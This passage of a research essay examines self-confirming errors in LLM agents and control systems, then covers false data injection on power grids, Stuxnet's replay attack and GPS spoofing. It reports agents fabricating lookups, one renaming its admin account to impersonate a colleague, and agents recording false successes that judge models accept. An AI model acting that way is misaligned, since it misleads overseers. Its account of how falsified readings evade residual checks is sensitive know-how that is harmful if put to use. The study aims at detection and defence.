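The same thing happens with fallible experts. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, one that calls for "left" and one that calls for "right", and experts choose correctly 90% of the time. The model happens to choose "left". If it counts this as an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

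P(left task) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

After a second "left", the probability is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. The model has still observed nothing about the task.

| "Left" choices so far | Belief in the left task, if choices count as an expert's | Chance that the next choice is "left" | Belief if choices count as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
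| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The belief makes the model more likely to repeat the same choice, and each repetition strengthens the belief. Without feedback, the model becomes almost certain of one task and is wrong half the time. As with the police urn, an early accident leads to what looks like a consistent record.

The last column shows the remedy, which is to treat the model's action as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Unlike an expert's choice, which depends on the task and so reveals something about it, the model's choice doesn't depend on the hidden fact. The belief should therefore stay at 0.5 until the action produces a result.

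Seeing the results of its actions doesn't always correct a model's false belief. Ortega and colleagues also modelled an expert playing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model picks machine 3 and treats that pick as an expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, rise sixfold. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall to a third of that, which is still double what they were before the pick.

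In one run, the model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. A second run also settled mostly on a wrong machine, and a third found the right one. In the other three runs, the model treated its choices as interventions, and by the end it was choosing the best machine almost every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

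Language models learn from text by people who often know things that the text doesn't show. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason to, so if the model treats its own sentence as if a person had written it, it will take the guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and may build further claims on it.

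Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect should be small when observations reveal a lot about the hidden fact. It disappears if the experts knew nothing that the model can't see. On this account, an agent that can look up the true author should soon recover.

### Learning that a guess is only a guess

Douglas and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own attempts would remove the false confidence. They used a simulated padlock with a code of 15 switch settings. Ten were the same in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the training games knew the whole code and always opened the lock. A small model trained on these games could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest. It also learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches, so it predicted that its own guesses would work.

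The researchers compared the model's predicted chance of an open lock with the true chance, using a measure that is zero when the two agree. Then they let the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it further on those games.

| | After training on experts | After further training on its own games |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between predicted and true chance of success | 1.39 | 0.18 |
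| Locks opened | 16.3% | 17.1% |

The false confidence fell by almost nine-tenths, while the success rate hardly changed. The model had learned only to stop treating its guesses as knowledge, since practice can't reveal a code that changes every time.

The labels came from the game, not the model, which is essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text, mixed with everyone else's, will only confirm its errors.

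Most assistants now learn from scored examples of their own outputs. If the padlock result carries over, this kind of delusion should be weaker in current agents than in models trained only to predict text. But Douglas and colleagues tested small models on simple games, and nobody has shown how much of large agents' behaviour this mechanism explains. The agent studies described below record only what the agents did, which leaves several explanations open.

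### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, and for anything in the record that contradicted it before the run failed.

They found such evidence in 68 runs, or 72%. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for checking the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

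The median error began 18% of the way through the run. About 42% of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have looked something up when it had not, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In 32 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the record when the error began.

Noticing a problem seldom helped. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Only four of these responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the agents soon returned to the same loop in a different form.

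Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run from another benchmark, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex. It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

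For the next 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its false name. Because the agent believed it had asked Alex, it had reason to expect silence for a while, and waiting produced that silence. The belief worked like a decoy in this respect, but unlike a true decoy, it should have become less plausible with every silent turn, and the record already showed who had received the message.

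Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so the 88% figure does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence across all runs. An agent that uses the evidence will often succeed, which excludes it from the sample. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs and ignore it in 100, all of which fail. If 14 of the other 900 fail for different reasons, agents ignored the evidence in 88% of the failures but in only 10% of all the runs.

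The annotator was also a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and the study didn't check its labels against a human's. An annotator who knows that a run failed may see a warning in a message that looked ambiguous at the time. The labels have some outside support. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. In about 16 of the 95 runs, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written, so those failures weren't entirely due to beliefs.

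### Reporting a success that never happened

An agent's last chance to catch an error is when it decides that the task is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has paid a refund, but the database has no record of one.

Advani examined two sets of simulated tasks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In AppWorld, they write code to operate apps for email, payments, music and shopping. In both, a program checks the final state, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent claims.

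In AppWorld, an agent can record a status of success or failure at the end of a task. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status and found that 1,425 of them (75.8%) were false successes, meaning the agent had recorded success. The 75.8% applies only to some of the failed runs, not to all tasks, because Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success and 3,120 runs that stopped without recording a status. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs.

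In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent looked up transactions or songs, changed nothing, and recorded that it had finished. False successes made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, at 88% of those with a status. On these tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Among the models in tau2-bench, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked rather than check whether it had. In terms of the three conditions for a self-confirming loop, the agent stopped because it falsely believed the work was complete, and it judged completion from its own account without reading the database.

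False successes made up only 3% of failures in the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This is consistent with the idea that outside evidence breaks the loop. But no other setting had such a check, and this one also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

### Why other models believed the claims

Many companies use a second language model to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani tested five such judges on a mixture of false and real successes from tau2-bench, using five kinds of instructions. The best AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not raise it.

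Three of the judges rated runs as more complete, by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, when they ended with confident phrases like "successfully", whether or not anything had happened. When the judges compared two kinds of failure, they were much more likely to recognise one that the agent had admitted.

The closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it helped most judges only a little. The rest of the record was also the agent's account of its own work. It still contained usable clues, since a simple program trained on word patterns in labelled examples reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. That program had learned the typical wording of false claims and did not check whether claims were true.

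Advani reports similar trouble in AppWorld, where the best judge had an AUC of 0.54. This result is hard to interpret because every run in that test had failed. A perfect judge would have rated them all as failures, which would have given it an AUC of 0.5.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The AppWorld agents used GPT-4o and other models from the same period, and the judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates may well be lower today, but a newer judge that reads only the agent's account would still lack independent evidence.

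### A clean record over an uncorrected error

Many systems shorten an agent's record when it grows too long, repair it after a mistake or summarise it for another agent. Removing old errors may keep a model from copying them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the record is corrected but the environment isn't.

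In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent stored a wrong entry. They edited the record in different ways, left the grid unchanged, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then counted how many of the next two or three squares that still needed correct entries were filled in correctly at the end.

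| Record given to the next model | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and the correct entry | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the correct entry | 43.7% |

The last two records contain the same correct entry. If the model copied what it read, the rewritten record should have helped, but the model did worse with it than with the unedited one. A plausible reason is that the model used the record as a list of remaining work and so did not return to a finished square. That doesn't explain most of the loss, which was on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this part.

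The true note also differed from the false action in ways other than being true. It came as a message from the user, left the error visible and made clear that there was work to do. So although the experiment shows that cleaning the record can do harm, it can't show that falsehood alone caused the harm.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the environment. In 65 AppWorld tasks, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then either kept the change or undid it. The record contained a receipt showing either success or failure. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task.

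| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45% | 38% |

A true receipt led to better results in both columns. The false success receipt harmed results the most, but in about half of the runs with that receipt and a missing change, the model made the request again.

In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. If the row were a payment, the agent would have paid twice. The failure receipt's wording may have contributed, because it included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

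The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, and in the original AppWorld runs every successful change they checked was in the database. A related mismatch was common in the grid tasks, where 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished contained a wrong entry that a receipt had confirmed as stored. The receipts accurately confirmed that the software had stored the entry, but not that the entry was correct, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

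### Searches that return what they ask for

When an unsure agent looks for more evidence, a mistaken belief can shape the search. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) describes this danger for agents that decide whether two records refer to the same company or person. An agent that wrongly suspects a match may search for both names together. The results will be relevant to the query, and the agent may take them as confirmation. Beránek calls this apparent verification. The paper proposes the mechanism but does not test it.

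The strength of such evidence depends on how often the search would return agreeing material if the belief were false. Suppose a search for two company names finds a page mentioning both 90% of the time when they are the same company, and 80% of the time when they aren't. Finding such a page should raise an agent's confidence that they are the same company from 50% to only 53%. An agent that assumes separate companies appear together only 10% of the time would raise it to 90%.

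People make a similar mistake in a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and try other sets of numbers to discover it. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, which also fits the real rule of "any increasing numbers". To expose the error, they would have to try a set that the suspected rule forbids, such as 1, 2, 3. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies language models that propose hypotheses and choose their own tests, and traces the bias to their choice of evidence.

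Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong suggestion affects searches. They wrote short documents about invented people and events so that models could not rely on memory. Each model had to use keyword search to answer questions such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In some runs, the user added a wrong name and asked the model to check it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this lowered the model's accuracy and the share of runs in which it found or opened a document supporting the right answer.

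| Model | Accuracy | Found contrary document | Opened contrary document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The other models failed at different points. The two GPT models often didn't find the contrary document. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. The last three models in the table usually opened it but still gave more wrong answers.

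Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading answer had mixed results. It raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30, even though GLM-5 opened hardly any more documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. These results and the 95 failed runs suggest that finding the evidence and using it are separate problems.

The search tool may have exaggerated the effect, because it ranked documents by the words they shared with the query. A model that typed the wrong name would get documents containing that name, whatever its reason for typing it. The suggestion also came from a user, so some models may have been deferring to them. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effect was smaller and less consistent.

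The order of the results also mattered. In a separate test that allowed only three searches or document openings, Xiao and Yu listed a document supporting the wrong answer either before or after one supporting the right answer. Listing the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by between 8 and 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When they gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten. The two tests differed in several ways, but the results suggest that an early misleading document does more harm when the model must choose what to read next.

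### Do models favour their own output?

A simpler explanation for many of these failures would be that models generally trust their own work more than other people's. Studies of language models as judges have often found that they rate their own answers highly, but a good model's answers may deserve high ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

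Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this kind of correction can leave a large error. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by guessing. To account for this, the researchers measured how often the same judge picked an equally wrong answer from another model. After they subtracted that rate, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons.

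The remaining bias was large in some cases. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer over a better one 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. By contrast, when judging news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries 18 points less often than other models' weaker summaries. These are mostly older models, and the study doesn't establish how common the remaining bias is in current ones.

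Other work suggests that a model's bias towards its own work depends on whether it can tell whose work it is judging. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked models to judge selections, which carry fewer clues to their author than written text does. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

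*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a judge model's bias toward its own answers remained even among answers equally predictable to the judge, so familiar wording could not fully explain it. On coding tasks, the bias was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own.

These results could matter for agents, because an agent's record normally marks which messages are its own. In the most direct test so far, Xiao and Yu gave agents notes on ten steps of fruitless searching and described them either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. The description made no detectable difference to how often any of the ten models switched to a more productive line of search.

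The content of the earlier work did matter. With a record of ten fruitless steps, Qwen3-Next found a productive line in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models also became less likely to switch, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

The evidence therefore suggests that some models favour their own output on some tasks, but it does not support a general bias that would explain why agents hold on to false beliefs. A record can mislead a model whether or not it wrote the record. Advani's judges accepted false claims that they had not written, and most of the models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested were continuing another model's work.

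Using a different model as the reviewer is therefore only a partial safeguard. It avoids direct self-preference, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models that came from their own family or behaved similarly to them. And a reviewer given only the agent's account of a refund has no better evidence than the agent had. A query to the payment database would show whether the refund exists.

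## Can an attacker make a control system confirm a false state?

A query to a payment database can expose an agent's false report of a refund, but only if nobody has tampered with the database. The wrong readings described so far were accidents, and accidental errors often conflict with some other reading. An attacker can choose errors that are consistent with each other, so a system that tests its readings for consistency will accept them all.

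### Two meters that agree

Suppose two equally trusted meters measure a flow of 10 units, and one reads 3 units too high. The readings are 13 and 10, and the best estimate of the flow is their average, 11.5. The residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the estimate, are +1.5 and −1.5. If the control centre's alarm threshold is below 1.5, the error will trigger the alarm.

If both meters read 3 too high, the estimate is 13 and both residuals are zero. A controller that has to keep the flow at 10 will reduce it by 3, so both meters then read 10 while the true flow is 7. This is the same false equilibrium as the thermostat's, and the second meter does not prevent it.

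Even a third meter that reads correctly may not help. With readings of 13, 13 and 10, the estimate is 12 and the residuals are 1, 1 and −2. The correct meter has the largest residual, so a procedure that discards the reading with the largest residual would keep the two false ones. The Airbus with two frozen sensors lost its only valid reading in much the same way.

### Why the residual doesn't change

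In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that this works for whole networks. A control centre estimates the state of a power grid from many meters, using the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state, and e is the list of random meter errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, based on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold.

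Now suppose an attacker picks any change of state c and adds Hc to the readings. They become H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what honest meters would show if the true state were x + c. The estimate therefore shifts by c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, including the noise, so a stricter threshold would not help. In the example with two meters, H is a column of two ones and c is 3.

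Engineers already knew that related errors could make a good reading look like the worst one, and had developed methods to deal with this. But Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods still relied on a large residual to detect errors.

An error that isn't of the form Hc can also do some harm. Adding 3 to one meter's reading is the same as adding 1.5 to both readings, then raising one by 1.5 and lowering the other by 1.5. The shared part shifts the estimate, and only the other part appears in the residuals. If the control centre tolerates residuals of up to 1, an attacker who controls a single meter can add 2 to its reading and shift the estimate by 1. In a longer version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) calculate the upper limit on such errors when an attacker controls too few meters to make a falsification fully undetectable.

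### What the attacker must know and control

The longer version also reports simulated attacks on five standard test grids. In each grid, an attacker could create some undetectable error by falsifying four well-chosen meters. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, changing one chosen part of the state without affecting the rest usually required falsifying about 10 meters and always fewer than 40. These numbers are small because each point in a grid connects directly to only a few others. An attacker who could not choose the meters needed 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

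The main objection is that few attackers could meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. Four of the five test grids are based on parts of the American grid in the early 1960s or are smaller still, so the meter counts are a poor guide to any particular modern network.

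The proof also uses a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate in large grids. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2017) explains that an attacker can also defeat the more accurate nonlinear test by supplying the readings that would follow from the false state. To do this, the attacker must know the current estimate as well as the grid. To operators, demand appears to have moved from some places to others while the total has stayed the same, so a check on total demand would not reveal the attack.

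Later work has weakened the objection about what an attacker must know. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) constructs undetectable attacks from recorded data, which is possible in principle because unaltered readings already show which combinations of values are consistent. The attacker still has to falsify several meters at once, which is probably the harder requirement. The theorem proves what a residual test can detect, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone is likely to attack a grid this way.

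### Protecting some of the meters

If the attacker can't alter a particular meter, c must be a change that this meter would not register. When all the meters measure a single flow, protecting one is enough to expose the attack, because any false change in the flow would make the other readings differ from the protected meter's.

A grid needs many more protected meters. The longer version by Liu and colleagues implies that an undetectable falsification always exists if there are fewer protected meters than state variables and the attacker can alter every unprotected meter. The largest test grid has 300 state variables, so complete protection would require securing at least 300 of its 1,122 meters, and the secured meters must together determine the whole state. Protecting fewer can still be worthwhile because it can force the attacker to falsify more of the remaining meters.

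Authenticating a meter's data lets the control centre tell whether anyone changed a reading on the way. This doesn't help if someone has altered the meter itself or its calibration.

### Stuxnet's 21-second recording

An attacker who can't calculate consistent readings can record readings from normal operation and replay them to the control system while the real process does something else. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that a replay attack requires no detailed knowledge of the system's parameters or control logic.

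The documented case is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* from the malware's code and public information about the plant. An early version recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The control room screens and any alarm software received the recording.

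The plant's main control program kept running on the false readings, but the malware had cut it off from the machinery, so its decisions no longer affected anything and it doesn't meet the first condition for a self-confirming loop. The smaller controllers that were supposed to relieve excess pressure match the pattern much better. Langner believes, though he isn't certain, that the malware changed the calibration of their sensors so that every pressure looked normal. The controllers therefore kept the relief valves shut, and the readings stayed normal as the gas built up, so the operators had no reason to act either.

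Stuxnet's better-known second version raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop. According to Langner, it suspended the control program, so the stored speed readings stopped changing, and it did not replay old readings as most accounts say. Since the speed is normally constant, an old value looked right. Workers in the hall could probably have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

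Nobody outside the plant knows how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that the problems visible in inspection reports from 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet does show that somebody obtained very detailed knowledge of a guarded plant, the kind that critics of the grid attacks consider unrealistic. But such knowledge goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless.

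### A signal that the recording can't contain

The recorded readings used in a replay attack are consistent with each other, but they don't respond to new commands. Mo and Sinopoli, who analysed these attacks in 2009, proposed using this lack of response to detect them. The controller adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it.

Suppose that the ship in the earlier example has a controller that cancels the whole measured deviation at each step, after which a random disturbance w with variance 1 pushes the ship off course again. Without a watermark, the controller predicts a reading of zero, so its prediction error is w. During a replay, the prediction error is an old disturbance, w′, which looks just like a new one. The controller corrects the ship's recorded deviations instead of its current ones, so after 100 steps the ship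 is typically about 14 units off course, while the readings still show about 1.

Now the controller adds a random amount v to each command. It predicts that the next reading will be v, and in normal operation its prediction error is still w. A replayed reading contains an old watermark, v′, so the error becomes

v′ + w′ − v

The current watermark now appears in the prediction error with a minus sign. The controller knows v, so it can test whether the error is correlated with it. The table shows roughly how many readings a simple test needs for a 2.3% probability each of a false alarm and a missed attack.

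| Variance of the watermark | Increase in the ship's average squared deviation | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 340 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 86 |
| 1 | 100% | 36 |

Faster detection therefore means worse steering, even when nobody is attacking. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) look for the watermark that best balances detection against steering, and give a method for systems whose parameters the designer has to learn during operation. Designers can also add the watermark only some of the time, which disturbs the steering less but can delay detection. Or they can mark the sensor data and remove the mark before the controller uses them. This leaves the steering unaffected, but according to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, it may fail if the attacker can read the data before the mark is added.

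A watermark on the commands has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can see the commands and knows how the system responds can calculate the readings that the controller expects. A watermark might not have exposed Stuxnet, which sat between the control program and the machinery. A simpler check for repeated readings could have exposed it, since the noise in real sensor readings doesn't repeat exactly every 21 seconds.

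Watermarks also fail to detect a steady offset. If an attacker adds 3 to every reading of the ship's deviation, the ship settles 3 units to one side of its course, but the readings still respond correctly to each command. The prediction error is w, as without an attack, except when the offset begins. A protected second sensor would reveal the offset, so the two defences detect different attacks.

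### False positions from the sky

Satellite navigation is much easier to falsify than a power grid. Civilian GPS signals are typically not encrypted or authenticated, so a stronger false signal can take over any receiver within range. This attack, called spoofing, doesn't require access to the vehicle or any knowledge of its design. Jamming only blocks the real signal.

On the night of 1–2 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 flying from London was descending towards Bacău in Romania. Preliminary data in BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air* show that the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the radio beam marking the approach, although its navigation system indicated "HIGH ACCURACY". That label depends on the system's own estimate of its error, which, like the variance in a Kalman filter, can be small even when the position is wrong.

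The crew had evidence that the position was wrong. The aircraft had reported GPS faults several times, and a timeline in Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* shows that controllers told the crew that the radar and cockpit positions differed by 3.5 miles. Ten minutes later the terrain alarm sounded. The crew climbed away and landed safely with directions from the controllers.

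The timeline comes from the airline's internal investigation, which blamed spoofing but also mentioned fatigue, high trust in GPS and confirmation bias. The airline has an interest in blaming an outside cause, and the official inquiry was still open when Deșteptarea reported the findings. If the airline is right, the aircraft's systems were in a self-confirming loop until a warning interrupted it, as on XL Airways flight 888T.

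The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that an analyst concluded false signals had given the crew a wrong position. The operator had not publicly confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

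Ship-tracking data support the analyst. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for ships that appeared to be on land, to travel faster than 60 knots or to jump more than 5 kilometres from their predicted path, and then for places where this happened to many ships at once. They found 31 such areas, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. One area was where the MSC Antonia later ran aground, and it showed the same false pattern in January 2025. This makes spoofing a likely cause of the grounding, though the data can't show what the crew relied on that day.

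The method detects spoofing by looking for agreement between ships, because unrelated ships don't all make the same impossible movement by accident. This reverses the logic of the grid's residual test, in which agreement between meters makes false readings look true. But the method can detect only crude spoofing. A false position that drifted slowly from the true one would pass all three tests, even if the error grew to a few hundred metres, which is enough to put a ship on a reef. It could also get past a navigation filter's gate, because each innovation would be small.

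### Checks that don't use the satellites

Aviation offers the best evidence of how common spoofing is, although the figures are rough. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a count by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher. Larger totals in the press often combine spoofing with jamming.

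The difference matters because a pilot usually knows when the signal is missing. The US Army relies on this at its White Sands range in New Mexico, where some tests involve false GPS signals. *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) explains that the Army surrounds the range with jammers so that the false signals can't mislead civilian aircraft. In effect, the Army treats a missing position as safer than a wrong one, though a missing position isn't harmless either. Four people died in May 2026 when a medical plane crashed into a mountain while the military was jamming GPS in the area. Pilots had received a warning about the jamming. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that investigators won't name a cause until 2027.

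Inertial navigation systems don't use radio signals, so spoofing can't change their measurements. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a recommendation to use these systems and ground beacons as cross-checks. However, many aircraft combine inertial and satellite data, and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warns in *GNSS radio frequency interference and signal manipulation* that false satellite data can override more robust sensors. The cross-check is useful only if the aircraft also keeps an inertial position that the satellites have not corrected. That position drifts, and if it can be off by 2 miles after a few hours, the cross-check would reveal the 4-mile error at Bacău but not an error of half a mile.

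Spoofing can also impair the ground-proximity warning system, a crew's last defence against flying into terrain. A 2024 workgroup report by OpsGroup, an association of pilots and other flight-operations staff, is among the meeting papers of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. It lists this as the workgroup's greatest safety concern, because the system may not work correctly after spoofing, even once the real signal returns. The system also gives many false alarms, and one airline pilot told ABC 17 News that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain warnings to silence them. The Bacău crew obeyed its warning, but repeated false alarms might lead another crew to ignore a real one.

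Ships can also check their position with older methods, such as radar, depth soundings and compass bearings on landmarks. In October 2026 the British government advised mariners to plan for losing satellite navigation and to practise the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). Practice matters because these checks work only if somebody makes them often enough. At 15 knots, a ship that checks its position every ten minutes travels 2.5 nautical miles between checks.

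## How can a self-confirming loop be detected and broken?

A check is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the estimate it tests. For example, a ship's crew can catch a false satellite position with radar because radar does not rely on satellite signals. A second satellite receiver would help much less, since the same false signal would probably affect it too.

### What a shared cause costs

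Suppose two checks each miss 5% of faults. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss the same fault in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a common power supply, disables both checks 2% of the time. Each check also fails by itself in 3.06% of the remaining cases, so its total is still 5%. The probability that both fail is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209

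or about 2.1%, more than eight times as high.

| Number of checks | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.00% |

When two checks share a power supply, adding a third on the same supply barely reduces the risk. Giving one of the first two its own supply would reduce it far more.

Language models can make the same mistakes because of similarities in their training data and design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlated errors, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. On one leaderboard in that study, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (cited in Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed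 33% of the time.

Repeating a check with the same model has a similar weakness. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) compared one simulated verdict with a majority vote of five. With independent errors, the vote raised the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers from 66% to 77%. When the errors shared a cause in the prompt, this average accuracy reached only 71%. When an adversary aligned most of the errors, the vote did slightly worse than a single verdict.

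*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of a checker that marks eight answers to the same question during training. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent results is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of results and ρ is their correlation. The checker's eight results are therefore equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent results.

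Song tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

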